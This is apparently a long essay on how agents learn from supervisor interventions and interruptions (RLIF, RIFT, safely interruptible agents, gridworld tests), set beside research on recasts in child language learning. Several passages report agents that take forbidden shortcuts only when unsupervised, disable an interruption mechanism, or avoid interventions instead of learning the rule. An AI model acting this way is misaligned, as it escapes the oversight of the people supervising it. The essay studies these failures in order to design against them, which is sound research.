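A supervisor wants the agent to stay out of a forbidden region, but the training signal records only whether someone intervened. So the agent can learn to avoid interventions without learning the rule behind them. Whether it learns the rule depends on where the supervisor is looking, what other rewards the agent receives and how the program records an interruption.

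### Two targets in two states

Suppose the vehicle can drift to either side of the line, and is 5 metres to the left as often as it is 5 metres to the right, whatever it did before. The supervisor's rule for both sides forbids holding an outward course and permits steering back. But the supervisor sits on the left and sees that side much better.

| State | Chance of an intervention if the agent holds course | Chance if it steers back |
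|---|---|---|
| 5 metres left | 0.9 | 0 |
| 5 metres right | 0.1 | 0 |

An agent that only minimises interventions will steer back on both sides, so here it also obeys the rule. Even a 10 per cent risk is enough, because the agent gains nothing by holding course. Small changes to the example break the match:

- If the supervisor never looks right, both actions there have an intervention rate of zero, and the agent has no reason to prefer the permitted one.
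- If the supervisor mistakes a sharp return from the right for a fault 20 per cent of the time, holding course becomes the better way to avoid interventions.
- If holding course saves time worth 0.3 points and each intervention costs 1 point, the agent expects to lose 0.6 by holding course on the left and to gain 0.2 on the right. It will obey the rule only on the left.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, tested a situation like the last one. An agent crosses a small grid to a goal, and a shortcut runs over a tile where the agent loses 30 points, but only if a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half the runs, and the agent can see when. Two standard learning programs, A2C and Rainbow, both learned to take the shortcut only when the supervisor was absent, so they had learned when the tile was penalized but not that it was forbidden. Leike and colleagues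 expected this, since nothing in the programs' reward discouraged taking the shortcut unsupervised.

### The geometry of avoiding interventions

Pronovost and colleagues work out how much an agent can learn from avoiding interventions alone. They represent the supervisor as a function φ(*s*, *a*), the probability of a stop when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. They represent a policy by how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits counting for less:

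*d*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(*s*_t = *s* and *a*_t = *a*)

The policy's intervention rate is then the sum of *d*(*s*, *a*)φ(*s*, *a*) over all pairs. The visit patterns that policies can achieve form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat sides. Because the intervention rate is a weighted sum, the visit patterns that minimise it form one face of the polytope, which may be a corner, an edge or something larger.

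In the two-state example, let *x* and *y* be the probabilities of holding course on the left and on the right. With the probabilities in the table, the intervention rate is 0.45*x* + 0.05*y*, which is lowest only when both *x* and *y* are zero. If the supervisor never looks to the right, the rate is 0.45*x*, which is lowest when *x* is zero, whatever the value of *y*.

Pronovost and colleagues call interventions informative if all the policies on the minimal face earn nearly the same true reward. If a supervisor stops every departure from the best action, the face shrinks to a single point, and an agent that avoids interventions solves the task. If the supervisor stops only one bad action in one state, the face remains large and includes many useless policies.

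If some policy avoids interventions completely, the face consists of exactly those policies that stick to certain actions in each state. These exclude any action that risks an immediate stop or could lead to a state where a stop is unavoidable. The agent can therefore learn to steer away from a stop well before it would happen. But φ describes what the supervisor does, not what they would tolerate, so policies on the face can still take a forbidden action that nobody ever stops.

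Interventions also can't tell the agent which policy on the face to choose. Pronovost and colleagues prove that no method of choosing works for every task: if the face contains more than one visit pattern, any choice is wrong for some reward. Their own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), starts from a prior policy π₀, such as one cloned from demonstrations, and minimises the discounted total of

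φ(*s*, *a*) + ω KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term measures how far the new policy π departs from the prior in each state, and ω sets its weight. When ω is very small, RIFT in effect selects the intervention-free policy closest to the prior. The exact solution has a lower intervention rate than the prior unless the prior's rate is already at the minimum, in which case the two rates are equal. RLIF, by contrast, scores all intervention-free policies equally, except that more random ones score higher.

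#### Landing or staying in the air

The difference shows up in Lunar Lander, a simulation where a spacecraft must land gently. In one test, a program stopped the craft only if it descended too fast near the ground. Both methods learned to avoid being stopped, but RLIF did so by staying away from the ground, while RIFT landed.

Pronovost and colleagues also made a more general supervisor program late or unreliable. The table shows the share of landings that succeeded afterwards, with no supervisor present.

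| Supervisor during training | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 62% | 99% |
| 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of violations | 20% | 95% |
| Needlessly stops about 90% of good runs | 67% | 91% |
| Needlessly stops about 99% of good runs | 59% | 61% |

RLIF's results varied widely between training runs, so the smaller differences in its column mean little. RIFT performed better with missed violations than with needless stops. A random miss only lowers the average penalty for a violation, whereas a needless stop also prevents the agent from seeing the rest of the run. But the misses in this test were spread evenly. A supervisor who can't see one side misses every violation there, so the agent receives no penalty for them.

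RIFT's success depended on the knowledge already in its prior. When Pronovost and colleagues built a prior from the intervention signal alone, that prior landed nearly half the time, and RIFT barely improved it. When the supervisor applied only horizontal criteria, RIFT's failures were crashes into the ground, which those criteria did not cover. The prior can fill gaps in the supervision only if it contains the missing knowledge. All the supervisors were programs, so the experiments don't show how well RIFT would work with human supervisors.

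### What the agent never sees

Interruptions also keep the agent from seeing what would have happened without them. If the supervisor always takes over at 6 metres, the hypotheses "there is danger beyond 6 metres" and "someone takes over at 6 metres" predict the same experience until the supervisor leaves the vehicle.

One response is to interrupt less where mistakes are harmless. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) recommends that a robot's operator complete the first three to five attempts, then let it explore within safety limits, even if it heads in the wrong direction. After five consecutive failures, the operator gives another full demonstration. The researchers found that this often worked better than frequent guidance. This practical advice comes from one operator's experience, and it suits a robot reaching for a bin better than a vehicle near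 a ditch.

The way a program records a stop can also teach an agent to avoid interventions. Many reinforcement learning programs treat the end of a run as the end of all future reward. If the next state is worth 10 points and the discount factor γ is 0.99, recording a stop this way lowers the agent's expected return by 9.9 points before any penalty. Pronovost and colleagues trained a lander this way with no penalty for interventions. It still learned to avoid them, and its success rate collapsed. By the same arithmetic, an agent that expected negative rewards would learn to seek stops. To fix this, Pronovost and colleagues end the run but still count the estimated value of the next state, as if the run had continued.

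Deleting the interrupted steps can introduce its own bias. Suppose that holding course leads onto gravel half the time, and the supervisor interrupts whenever the vehicle reaches gravel. If the program deletes those steps, holding course never leads to gravel in the remaining data. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) proves that deletion is sound if the chance of an interruption depends only on the current state and action, and not on what follows. That condition fails when people wait to see how an action turns out before interrupting.

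### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, start from the opposite concern, that an agent will learn too much from interruptions. They describe a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The robot loses its reward on those trips, so it may learn to stay inside, even though nobody meant to forbid going out.

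They want the agent to obey each interruption but learn the task as if no more would come. An interruption scheme in their definition has three parts. A function *I* determines whether to interrupt, given what has happened so far. An interruption policy π_INT specifies what the agent must do instead. A number θ_t gives the probability that an interruption takes effect at time *t*. The agent then chooses its action with probability

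θ_t *I* π_INT(*a*) + (1 − θ_t *I*) π(*a*)

where π is its own policy. The agent is safely interruptible if, for every *I* and π_INT, there is some sequence of θ_t rising to 1 for which π still approaches the best policy for the uninterrupted task. Interruptions may change what the agent does, but in the long run they must not change what it would do if left alone.

#### Why Q-learning and Sarsa differ

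Orseau and Armstrong use an example with two states and two actions, *a* and *b*. In state 1, *a* earns 1 point and leads to state 2, while *b* earns 0.9 and keeps the agent in state 1. In state 2, *a* earns another point, but the supervisor may impose *b*, which earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.5, always choosing *a* is worth 2 points without interruptions, and always choosing *b* in state 1 is worth 1.8.

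Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that learn a value *Q* for each action in each state. After each step, they move the value towards a target:

- Q-learning: *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), using the best action available in the next state
- Sarsa: *r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′), using the action that the agent actually takes next

Suppose both algorithms start with the correct values for the uninterrupted task. The agent chooses *a* in state 1, and the supervisor then imposes *b* in state 2. Q-learning's target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, the same as without the interruption, because it uses the value of the best action in state 2, which is still 2. Sarsa uses the value of the imposed action, which is 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, so its target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If interruptions take effect half the time, Sarsa's targets average 1.75, and possible later interruptions lower them further. Always choosing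 *b* is worth 1.8, so Sarsa learns to choose *b* and stays in state 1, where the supervisor doesn't interrupt it.

Orseau and Armstrong's modified algorithm, Safe Sarsa, differs from Sarsa only in that it draws *a*′ from the agent's own policy instead of using the action the supervisor imposed. It then learns the same values as uninterrupted Sarsa would.

These results hold in the limit of endless learning in a finite set of states, and they require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. θ_t therefore has to rise slowly enough to allow this exploration. In one of the schedules, with its constant set to 1, an interruption still fails to take effect 1 time in 100 after 10,000 visits to a state. El Mhamdi and colleagues use similar schedules and note that these allow for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, so θ_t could rise faster in practice. But the agent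 must also keep trying the forbidden actions, which makes the guarantee hard to use where a single violation would be catastrophic.

Q-learning is also not enough when several agents learn at the same time without seeing one another's actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues show that interrupting one agent changes the rewards of the others, which treat the change as part of the task. If every agent receives a signal whenever any of them is interrupted, they can delete those steps, which is sound under the model's assumptions.

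### The gridworld test and later work

Leike and colleagues turned this theory into one of the first standard tests. The agent's path to a goal runs through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent until the run ends. A longer path crosses a button that disables the interruption. The agent should ignore the button, although using it earns more reward on average. After a million steps of training, A2C, which like Sarsa learns from its own behaviour, used the button, while Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, did not use it.

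Rainbow passed only after a small change to its records. When an interruption replaced Rainbow's move, the program had to store the move that took place instead of the one Rainbow had proposed. Otherwise, Rainbow would have learned that the move it proposed left it stuck in the cell.

A second test shows how this indifference can be harmful. The agent can drink a flask of whisky on its way to some gold. Drinking earns a few points but makes most of the agent's later moves random. An agent that ignores changes to its actions will also ignore this effect of the whisky. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) ran four algorithms on the interruption test and on a simplified version of the whisky test.

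| Algorithm | Disabled the interruption? | Drank the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Virtual Sarsa uses the same idea as Safe Sarsa, and Empirical Sarsa uses the action actually taken. Evolution strategies keep the policies that earn the most reward overall. No algorithm behaved well in both tests, because each either accounted for changes to its actions or ignored them.

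Langlois and Everitt show that an algorithm's behaviour in these tests depends on the quantity it ends up optimising. Researchers had explained the earlier results by whether an algorithm learns from its own behaviour (on-policy) or can learn from another policy's (off-policy), but both versions of Sarsa are on-policy and they behave differently. A designer can get the right behaviour in both tests by having the program treat the supervisor's override as a change of action and the whisky's effect as part of the environment, but must know which is which to do so.

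An agent with no incentive to avoid interruptions may still handle them badly. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied simulated drones whose policies keep a memory of recent observations. While another controller flies the drone, this memory fills with the results of manoeuvres the policy did not choose. Collisions became more likely after the policy regained control. In the best design, giving the policy information about the interruption reduced these collisions by 74 per cent without making uninterrupted flights worse.

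### Keeping the evidence without rewarding its absence

Safe interruptibility removes the bias that interruptions cause, but it also discards the negative evidence they contain. That loses nothing if the designer has specified the reward correctly, as Orseau and Armstrong assume, because an interruption then adds no information. But if the reward omits the supervisor's rule, an agent that ignores interruptions never learns it. A vehicle rewarded only for speed would keep trying to hold course at 6 metres, and would succeed as soon as the supervisor left.

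Langlois and Everitt see some value in agents that keep choosing an action despite being interrupted. In another of their tests, the reward mistakenly favoured an action that the supervisor would block. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept choosing it and earned little reward, which made the flaw obvious. The interruptions therefore gave the designer useful evidence, though they did not help the agent.

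When the agent itself has to learn the rule, staying close to a good prior policy keeps it from abandoning the task to avoid interventions, but doesn't make up for poor supervision. If the prior holds course on the right and nobody ever intervenes there, RIFT gets no signal to change that behavior.

A learner could instead correct for how closely the supervisor watches each state by dividing each penalty by the probability of being caught. In the two-state example, this raises the 1-point penalty to about 1.1 points on the left and 10 points on the right. The expected penalty is then 1 point on both sides, which outweighs the 0.3 points from holding course. But the learner would need good estimates of those probabilities, and on the right it would have to learn from large penalties that rarely occur. The correction also can't help in states the supervisor never watches, because the learner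 receives no penalties there to scale up.

Reward learning could help in situations where nobody intervenes. Leike and colleagues suggest training a predictor of what the supervisor wants and using its output as the agent's reward, even when the supervisor is absent. Interventions then serve as labels for the predictor, and avoiding them does not in itself earn the agent any reward. If the supervisor stops the agent for holding course on the left, the predictor could learn that holding course is wrong on the right as well. This works only if the same rule applies on both sides, and Leike and colleagues warn that agents can still exploit a predictor's errors where feedback is scarce. They suggest filling such gaps by asking people about hypothetical situations.

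They also mention continuing an interrupted run in simulation, which would show the agent what would have happened without the interruption. The simulator would have to be accurate in exactly the states where real data is scarce because of interruptions.

An agent could combine these ideas by learning the task with Q-learning or Safe Sarsa, unaffected by interruptions, while a separate predictor learned from the interruptions which actions to rule out. The warehouse robot would still be a problem, because a predictor trained on its shutdowns might learn to rule out going outside. With a second stop button for interruptions that imply no criticism, designers could exclude those shutdowns from the predictor's training data.

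## What do recasts in child language show, and how far does the comparison hold?

Children hear plenty of correct sentences, but people rarely tell them that one of their own is wrong. The closest most children get to a correction is a recast. *Negative Evidence on Negative Evidence* (Morgan, Bonamo and Travis, 1995) gives the example of a child who says "Lady hat on" and an adult who replies "The lady has a hat on?" The adult keeps the child's meaning and supplies the missing words without saying that anything was wrong.

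The dispute about recasts mixes up three questions, and a yes to one doesn't imply a yes to the next. The questions are whether adults respond differently to errors than to correct speech, whether children use that difference to correct their errors, and whether they could learn the language without it.

### Do adults respond differently to errors?

In 1970 Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon looked for the plainest kind of negative evidence, explicit feedback such as "Right" or "Wrong", and found no association between that feedback and whether the child's sentence was grammatical. Many linguists then took as a premise that children receive no negative evidence, and argued that inborn constraints must guide language learning instead. Morgan and colleagues call the empirical basis for that premise slim. It consisted of Brown and Hanlon's study, a few anecdotes and the lack of any clear demonstration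 to the contrary.

Explicit feedback is also mostly positive, and children rarely hear the word "wrong". *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow‐Up Questions* (2020) includes a word count from CHILDES, a large archive of transcribed conversations with children. "Right", "correct" and "yes" outnumbered "wrong", "incorrect" and "no" by about 20 to 1. The count doesn't measure how often the children deserved the praise.

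In 1984, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek, Rebecca Treiman and Maita Schneiderman reported that mothers were sensitive to ungrammatical sentences after all, in less obvious ways. According to Morgan and colleagues, that study and four others published by 1989 found that, in the early stages of learning, adults were more likely to expand or recast ungrammatical sentences, and more likely to repeat grammatical ones exactly or move the conversation on. The studies defined their categories differently, so it is impossible to say how closely they agreed.

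Individual replies are less clear-cut than the categories suggest. In another of Morgan and colleagues' examples, a child says "Sun fall down" and the adult answers "The sun fall down?" The adult adds the article but leaves the verb uncorrected, so a child who took the reply as fully correct would keep one of the two errors. Another adult repeats a child's "I don't got nose bleed" word for word. Adults also recast correct sentences, as when a child says "He turned the light on" and the parent agrees that he turned on the light.

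Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark extended the evidence in 2003 with recordings of five children aged two to four, three learning English and two learning French. Adults reformulated the children's errors significantly more often than they repeated the children's correct sentences, and did so at similar rates for errors of pronunciation, word form, word choice and syntax. The sample was small, but the result held in both languages. There is now little doubt that adults' replies carry some information about grammar, but researchers disagree about how much, and about whether children can use it.

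### Marcus's 85 repetitions

Marcus (1993), in *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, calls replies such as recasts "noisy feedback" because their frequency varies with the grammaticality of the child's sentence, but no single reply shows whether the sentence was grammatical. He objects that nobody had explained how a child could use this feedback, and calculates that a child would have to repeat a sentence verbatim at least 85 times to decide with reasonable certainty that it was ungrammatical.

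The reasoning behind a number like this is the same as for a supervisor who misses some violations and sometimes steps in needlessly. Let *q* be the probability that an adult recasts an ungrammatical sentence and *f* the probability that he or she recasts a grammatical one. The child says the same sentence *n* times, counts the recasts and compares the total with a cut-off. For the two possible totals to be far enough apart, *n* must be about

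*z*²(√(*q*(1 − *q*)) + √(*f*(1 − *f*)))² / (*q* − *f*)²

where *z* depends on how often the child may be wrong. It is 2.33 for an error rate of 1 per cent in each direction and 1.64 for 5 per cent. The square in the denominator does most of the damage, since halving the gap between *q* and *f* roughly quadruples the number of repetitions.

Suppose, for illustration, that adults recast 36 per cent of ungrammatical sentences and 15 per cent of grammatical ones. With a 1 per cent error rate, the formula gives 86, about the same as Marcus's minimum. Different assumptions change the figure considerably.

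| What the child does | Recast rates, ungrammatical and grammatical | Replies needed |
|---|---|---|
| Counts recasts, 1% error rate | 36% and 15% | 86 |
| Counts recasts, 5% error rate | 36% and 15% | 43 |
| Updates the odds after each reply and stops at 99 to 1 either way | 36% and 15% | Roughly 35 to 45 on average |
| Counts recasts, 1% error rate | 20% and 12% | About 445 |

In the third row, the child starts with even odds that the sentence is ungrammatical. Each recast multiplies those odds by 2.4, and each other reply by about 0.75. This uses the same replies more efficiently, because the child can stop early when they happen to be clear.

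A far bigger change comes from dropping the requirement that the child repeat one sentence verbatim. Children don't learn whether sentences are grammatical one by one. Every sentence with a bare noun tests whether English allows a singular noun like "ball" without an article. Morgan and colleagues counted these errors in the transcripts of three children, Adam, Eve and Sarah. Adam left out the article 2,077 times in 29 recordings, or about 72 times per recording. If an adult replied each time, he would have had 86 replies to this one error before the end of the second recording. He also used an article correctly 2,253 times over the same period, so he could have compared the replies he got when he used the article with those he got when he left it out, without knowing *q* and *f* beforehand.

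To pool replies across sentences, though, the child must know that "See ball" and "Lady hat on" belong together because both lack an article, not because both are short or describe things in the room. A robot has much the same problem when a supervisor stops it, since it must work out which other actions the stop applies to. So Marcus's number is too high for a child who already groups sentences correctly, but it may be too low for one who doesn't. It also assumes that the replies are independent, but a parent's replies will change if the child says the same sentence 85 times.

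Marcus also objects that no kind of noisy feedback reaches all children, at all ages, for all types of error. This is a strong argument against any one kind being necessary. But children who do receive feedback may still use it, and different children could rely on different kinds.

His remaining objection is that the pattern may be an artefact of how researchers define replies. Nearly everything parents say is grammatical, so when a parent repeats a child's sentence exactly, that sentence was nearly always grammatical too. The difference in frequency then follows from the definition, even if parents aren't sensitive to errors. That is right about parents, but a learner can use the correlation whatever its cause. The more serious problem is that an exact repetition adds little, because hearing an adult say a sentence is already positive evidence for it, whoever said it first.

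### Putting the correct form next to the error

Marcus's calculation treats a recast as a yes-or-no signal, much like a stop. But a recast also gives the correct form, and it comes straight after the error. Matthew Saxton built his contrast theory on this in 1997. Suppose a child says "He buyed it" and an adult replies "Yes, he bought it". The child has heard two forms for one meaning, one of them from a more competent speaker. In Saxton's account, the conflict between them can give the child a reason to reject "buyed". If the child heard "bought" an hour later in an unrelated conversation, it would be only a positive example, and the child might start using it without dropping "buyed".

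Saxton tested this with 36 children with a mean age of five, using six invented irregular past tenses. Since the words were new, no child could have learned them at home. Each child heard some of the forms as corrections, directly after an error, and others as ordinary positive input. After corrections, the children reproduced the irregular form more often and persisted with their errors less often. Because every child got both kinds of input, differences between children can't explain the result. But the experiment measured only immediate effects, and five-year-olds have already learned most of their grammar.

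The theory also requires the child to assume that only one of the two forms can be right. This is false for many pairs in English, such as "turned the light on" and "turned on the light". A child who assumed it about every contrast would reject good sentences along with bad ones. The assumption may be safer for past tenses than for word order, because past-tense pairs such as "dreamed" and "dreamt" are exceptions.

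Sakai (2015, *Do Recasts Provide Second Language Learners with Negative Evidence?*) put the theory to a harder test with 97 Japanese university students, whose first language might lead them to accept sentences that English forbids. Some heard recasts of their errors, and others heard correct examples that were not linked to their errors. The correct examples alone brought no improvement on either of the two structures tested. Recasts had a medium-sized effect on adjective order, but only when students judged written or spoken sentences without time pressure, not when they had to produce or imitate them. Recasts didn't help with the other structure, a type of passive. This is partial support at best, and results from adults learning a second language in a classroom may not apply to small children. Ten examples of each structure were also very few for changing a habit.

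### Do the errors go away?

Chouinard and Clark found many signs that children notice adults' reformulations. The children repeated the corrected part, acknowledged it with a "yeah", or objected when the adult had misunderstood them. The objections are the most convincing evidence, because a child who rejects a reformulation must have compared it with what they meant. But these responses don't show that the error became rarer afterwards, since a child may repeat a correction and make the same error a minute later.

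Morgan and colleagues separate three things a child would have to do to learn from recasts. The child must first pick out recasts from other replies, but nothing in a recast's form marks it as one, because it is a recast only in relation to what the child has just said. The child must then interpret it as a correction, although adults also rephrase correct sentences, including their own. Finally, the child must revise his or her grammar. If recasts do lead children to discard ungrammatical forms, the first two steps must be happening somehow, so Morgan and colleagues looked directly for that outcome.

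They also distinguish learning a correct form from giving up an error, a distinction that earlier studies had blurred. Several of those studies found that children use a construction more after adults recast it. But a child may start saying "See the ball" and still say "See ball". Only a fall in the share of errors would show that the child had given up the incorrect form. Similarly, an agent that only copies its supervisor's recoveries can learn to recover from a mistake and still make it.

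Morgan and colleagues therefore tracked the share of correct uses for two constructions, articles and the auxiliary verb in questions such as "What can that do?" The data on articles alone covered 9,335 uses of nouns. Over intervals of 2 to 12 weeks, more recasts went with worse grammar later, the opposite of what we would expect if recasts worked as corrections. Morgan and colleagues call recasts "negative leading indicators" of grammaticality.

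The result does not show that recasts do harm. Adults may recast more when a child is having particular trouble with a construction, and that trouble may last for some weeks. Similarly, a robot that needed many takeovers this week will probably fail more often next week than one that needed few, even if the takeovers did no harm. The result does count against any strong and quick corrective effect, which should have been visible even if adults recast more when children were struggling. The data cover a very large number of sentences from a handful of children.

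Saxton, Phillip Backley and Clare Gallaway reached a more favourable result in 2005. They recorded 12 children in conversation twice, 12 weeks apart, and examined 13 types of grammatical error. For three types, children who had received more corrective input improved more. Neither of two kinds of positive input had this effect. Three is more than one would expect by chance, but not by enough to justify generalising to the other ten. This study was observational too, so it can't rule out that parents who correct more also differ in other ways.

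There is good evidence that children use corrections within the next few minutes, but only weak evidence that the effect lasts for a few months. I expect a long-term effect for some constructions and none for others, as both the 12-week study and Sakai's found, but the data don't support much more than that.

### Caregiver feedback in large corpora

Older studies covered only a few children because researchers coded the conversations by hand. Newer work uses software. *Automatic Annotation of Grammaticality in Child-Caregiver Conversations* (2024) describes a classifier trained on more than 4,000 hand-labelled utterances. Fourtassi (2026), in *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback*, reports that the classifier has since labelled 276,200 utterances from 321 children. At least 40 per cent of the errors were omissions of something obligatory, like the missing article in "See ball". Recasts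 suit these errors because an added word is easy to notice.

Much of this work is about a different reply, the clarification request. In Fourtassi's example, a child says "Need some milk", the caregiver says "Hm?" without giving the correct form, and the child tries again with "I need some milk". An earlier corpus study by Nikolaus, Prévot and Fourtassi found evidence that such requests, together with prompt replies, help children produce intelligible speech.

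A request like "Hm?" can also follow a correct sentence that the adult didn't hear. *The prompt hypothesis*, a 2005 study by Saxton and two colleagues, therefore counts such requests as corrective only if children change wrong to right more often than right to wrong after them. This is a sensible standard because children readily change an answer when a knowledgeable adult queries it, even neutrally. The researchers put two requests a minute into conversations with 45 children aged two and four.

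#### Training small language models on parents' replies

No one can ethically give one child recasts and withhold them from another for years, so researchers have begun to use small language models in place of children. In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (2026), Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi trained two-layer models on up to 10 million words of what adults say to children. They then trained a reward model to predict how caregivers would respond to a child's sentence. The language models generated sentences, and the researchers used the predicted responses as rewards to train them further.

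They compared several kinds of response. Structural alignment is how much the adult reuses the child's pairs of word classes, such as an article followed by a noun. Semantic contingency is how close the reply is in meaning to what the child said. The others were clarification requests, which counted against a sentence, and acknowledgements and warmth, which counted in its favour. The table shows the estimated percentage-point change in the probability that a generated sentence was grammatical, compared with the same model before this training.

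| Reward learned from | Models trained on 1 million words | Models trained on 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Clarification requests | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Acknowledgements | +1.7 (not significant) | +1.7 (not significant) |
| Warmth | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Semantic contingency | −9.2 | −6.1 |

Recasts may help to explain the seemingly opposite results in the top and bottom rows. If a child says "See ball" and an adult recasts it as "See the ball", the alignment score is zero because the sentences share no pair of adjacent word types. The child's sentence has a verb followed by a noun, while the adult's has a verb followed by an article and an article followed by a noun. If the child had said "See the ball" and the adult had repeated it, the score would have been 1. The alignment reward therefore tends to penalise the sentences that adults recast. Semantic contingency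 rewards them, because "See ball" and "See the ball" are almost identical in meaning. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may explain the drop in grammaticality, since adults preserve the meaning when they reformulate errors, and a learner rewarded for closeness in meaning is then rewarded for making errors.

Liu and colleagues attribute the success of structural alignment to a tendency among competent speakers, who don't mean to teach anything, to reuse a child's words more often when the words are well formed. Marcus dismissed nearly the same regularity as an artefact, but a learner could benefit from it.

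The experiment is good evidence that caregivers' replies contain usable information, but much weaker evidence that any one child could extract it. The reward model learned from the replies of a great many caregivers, so it gives, in effect, the average response to each kind of sentence, immediately and every time, with most of the noise removed. A child gets a single reply from one parent.

It is also unclear what the models learned. None of the caregiver rewards reliably improved scores on two standard tests, which check whether a model gives a higher probability to "The dogs in the park are jumping" than to "The dog in the park are jumping". Liu and colleagues point out that these tests overlap only partly with the errors that children make. But the results would also fit a model that had restricted itself to sentences it could get right, much like a lander that avoids being stopped by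 never approaching the ground. Samples from the alignment-trained models include "he is a turtle" and "i am a monkey". Liu and colleagues did, however, adjust for sentence length and take steps to keep the output varied.

### Could children do without it?

Marcus concludes that since noisy feedback is unnecessary, children must have internal mechanisms for unlearning their errors. This argument has a gap, because feedback from adults is not the only source of negative evidence. Ramscar et al. (2013) argue that children learn a lot from expected forms that fail to occur. A child who expects "mouses" and keeps hearing "mice" has evidence against "mouses", even if nobody responds to the child's own mistakes. This still requires an internal tendency to predict and to learn from failed predictions, but that tendency need not be specific to grammar.

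Language models strengthen the case that language can in principle be learned without direct correction. Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2025), in *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning*, accept that these models' abilities can be taken to show that statistical learning from language alone is enough. But they stress that people learn differently, through continuous feedback and social cues. Both points can be true, because a model trained on far more text than any child hears may not need the help a child gets from conversation.

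Morgan and colleagues argue that corrections are not equivalent to negative evidence in general, and could replace only some of the inborn constraints that linguists have proposed. This limit would apply even if recasts worked perfectly, partly because adults can correct only the errors that children make. If children never try a certain kind of ungrammatical sentence, corrections can't be what keeps them from it. A supervisor's interventions are limited in the same way, since they respond only to what the agent tries.

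### Recasts beside takeovers and stops

A takeover resembles a recast because someone more competent replaces the learner's attempt with a better one. A stop is closer to "Hm?", since it signals a problem and leaves the learner to find the solution. The comparison is useful, but it fails in several places.

| | Recast | Takeover | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the error complete? | Yes, the child has finished the sentence | Often not, and there may not have been one yet | Often not, and there may not have been one yet |
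| Does the goal stay the same? | Usually, since the adult keeps the child's meaning | Often, but the person starts from a later state | The run ends |
| Does the learner see an alternative? | Yes, and it is nearly always grammatical | Yes, but it may be no better | No |
| Does correct behaviour draw the same response? | Often | Sometimes, if the person is cautious or impatient | Sometimes, if the person is cautious or impatient |
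| What is the corrector trying to do? | Usually to understand and keep talking | To prevent harm or get the task done | To prevent harm |

#### Where the error begins and ends

A recast comes in the turn after a finished sentence, so the error is somewhere in that sentence, though the child may not know which word was wrong. A supervisor who takes over interrupts or prevents the error, and may be responding to several seconds of behaviour. That is why methods like EIL need a pre-intervention window. Anyone who applies the idea of contrast to robots has to choose the window's length without help from research on recasts, because the problem of locating an error in time hardly arises in conversation.

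#### Same goal, same state

Contrast theory requires two forms for one meaning. The equivalent for an agent is two actions for one goal in one state, which an ordinary takeover doesn't provide. The vehicle held course at 5 metres and the supervisor steered back at 6, so the two actions were taken in different states and don't directly compete. The comparison is much closer if the log also contains the action the agent would have taken at 6 metres, as in Guo and colleagues' system.

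Some evidence suggests that the contrast matters for machines as well. Cai and colleagues' driving agent did much worse when random actions replaced the ones the supervisor had rejected. The benefit came from pairing the right action with the agent's actual mistake, which is roughly what Saxton found with past tenses. The theory's weakness also applies to machines, because two different actions can both be acceptable, like the two ways of turning on a light. A pair of actions therefore shows a preference and only sometimes a prohibition.

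#### The quality of the alternative

Parents are expert speakers, so a child can nearly always trust the form they supply. A robot's supervisor may handle the controls badly, as the people in *Q-OIL* often did. Imitating the correction therefore works better for a child than for many robots, which have more reason to rely on the fact that somebody stepped in.

The two fields agree fairly well when the learner is not shown what to do instead. Clarification requests made the small language models more grammatical without showing them any correct forms, and LaND learned to stay on the sidewalk from disengagements alone. Both learners could find something better by themselves, since the language models had already been trained on a million words or more and the robot could try different steering commands.

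#### False alarms

Marcus's arithmetic applies unchanged to agents because it concerns rates of response, not language. An engineer who knows how often supervisors step in during good and bad behaviour can use the same formula to estimate how many observations the agent needs. The lesson from Adam's 2,077 missing articles also applies. An agent may need impractically many corrections to learn each situation separately, but it needs only a modest number to learn a whole class of situations, provided it has the right classes.

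But the rates don't apply to robots. Recasting takes a parent little effort, so parents do it freely after correct sentences. Taking control of a robot takes more effort, so needless takeovers should be rarer. A robot also doesn't have to recognise a correction, whereas a child must notice that an ordinary-sounding sentence was a variation on his or her own.

An engineer can still mistake a correction for approval. Liu and colleagues rewarded models when the reply was close in meaning to what the model had said, so they probably rewarded recasts as if they were praise. *Q-OIL* has to avoid a similar mistake with its bonus for human control.

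#### What the corrector wants

Parents mostly want to know what their child means. They will tolerate "See ball" for months, so by the standard used for agents it would be permitted. It is an error because it breaks the rules of English grammar, which the parent knows but isn't enforcing. The child needs to learn those rules, but parents respond to whether they understood the child, which is partly why their replies are noisy.

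A supervisor at the controls enforces their own standard, so an intervention shows the boundary more directly than a recast shows a rule of grammar. The pessimistic findings about recasts therefore don't show that interventions are equally weak evidence. Those findings apply more strongly when the supervisor intervenes for another reason, such as saving time, or when the agent should learn someone else's rule, such as a traffic law the supervisor rarely enforces. An edit to finished work is more like a recast than a takeover or a stop is, because the whole attempt can be compared with the corrected version.

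## What can software agents learn from users' edits and interruptions?

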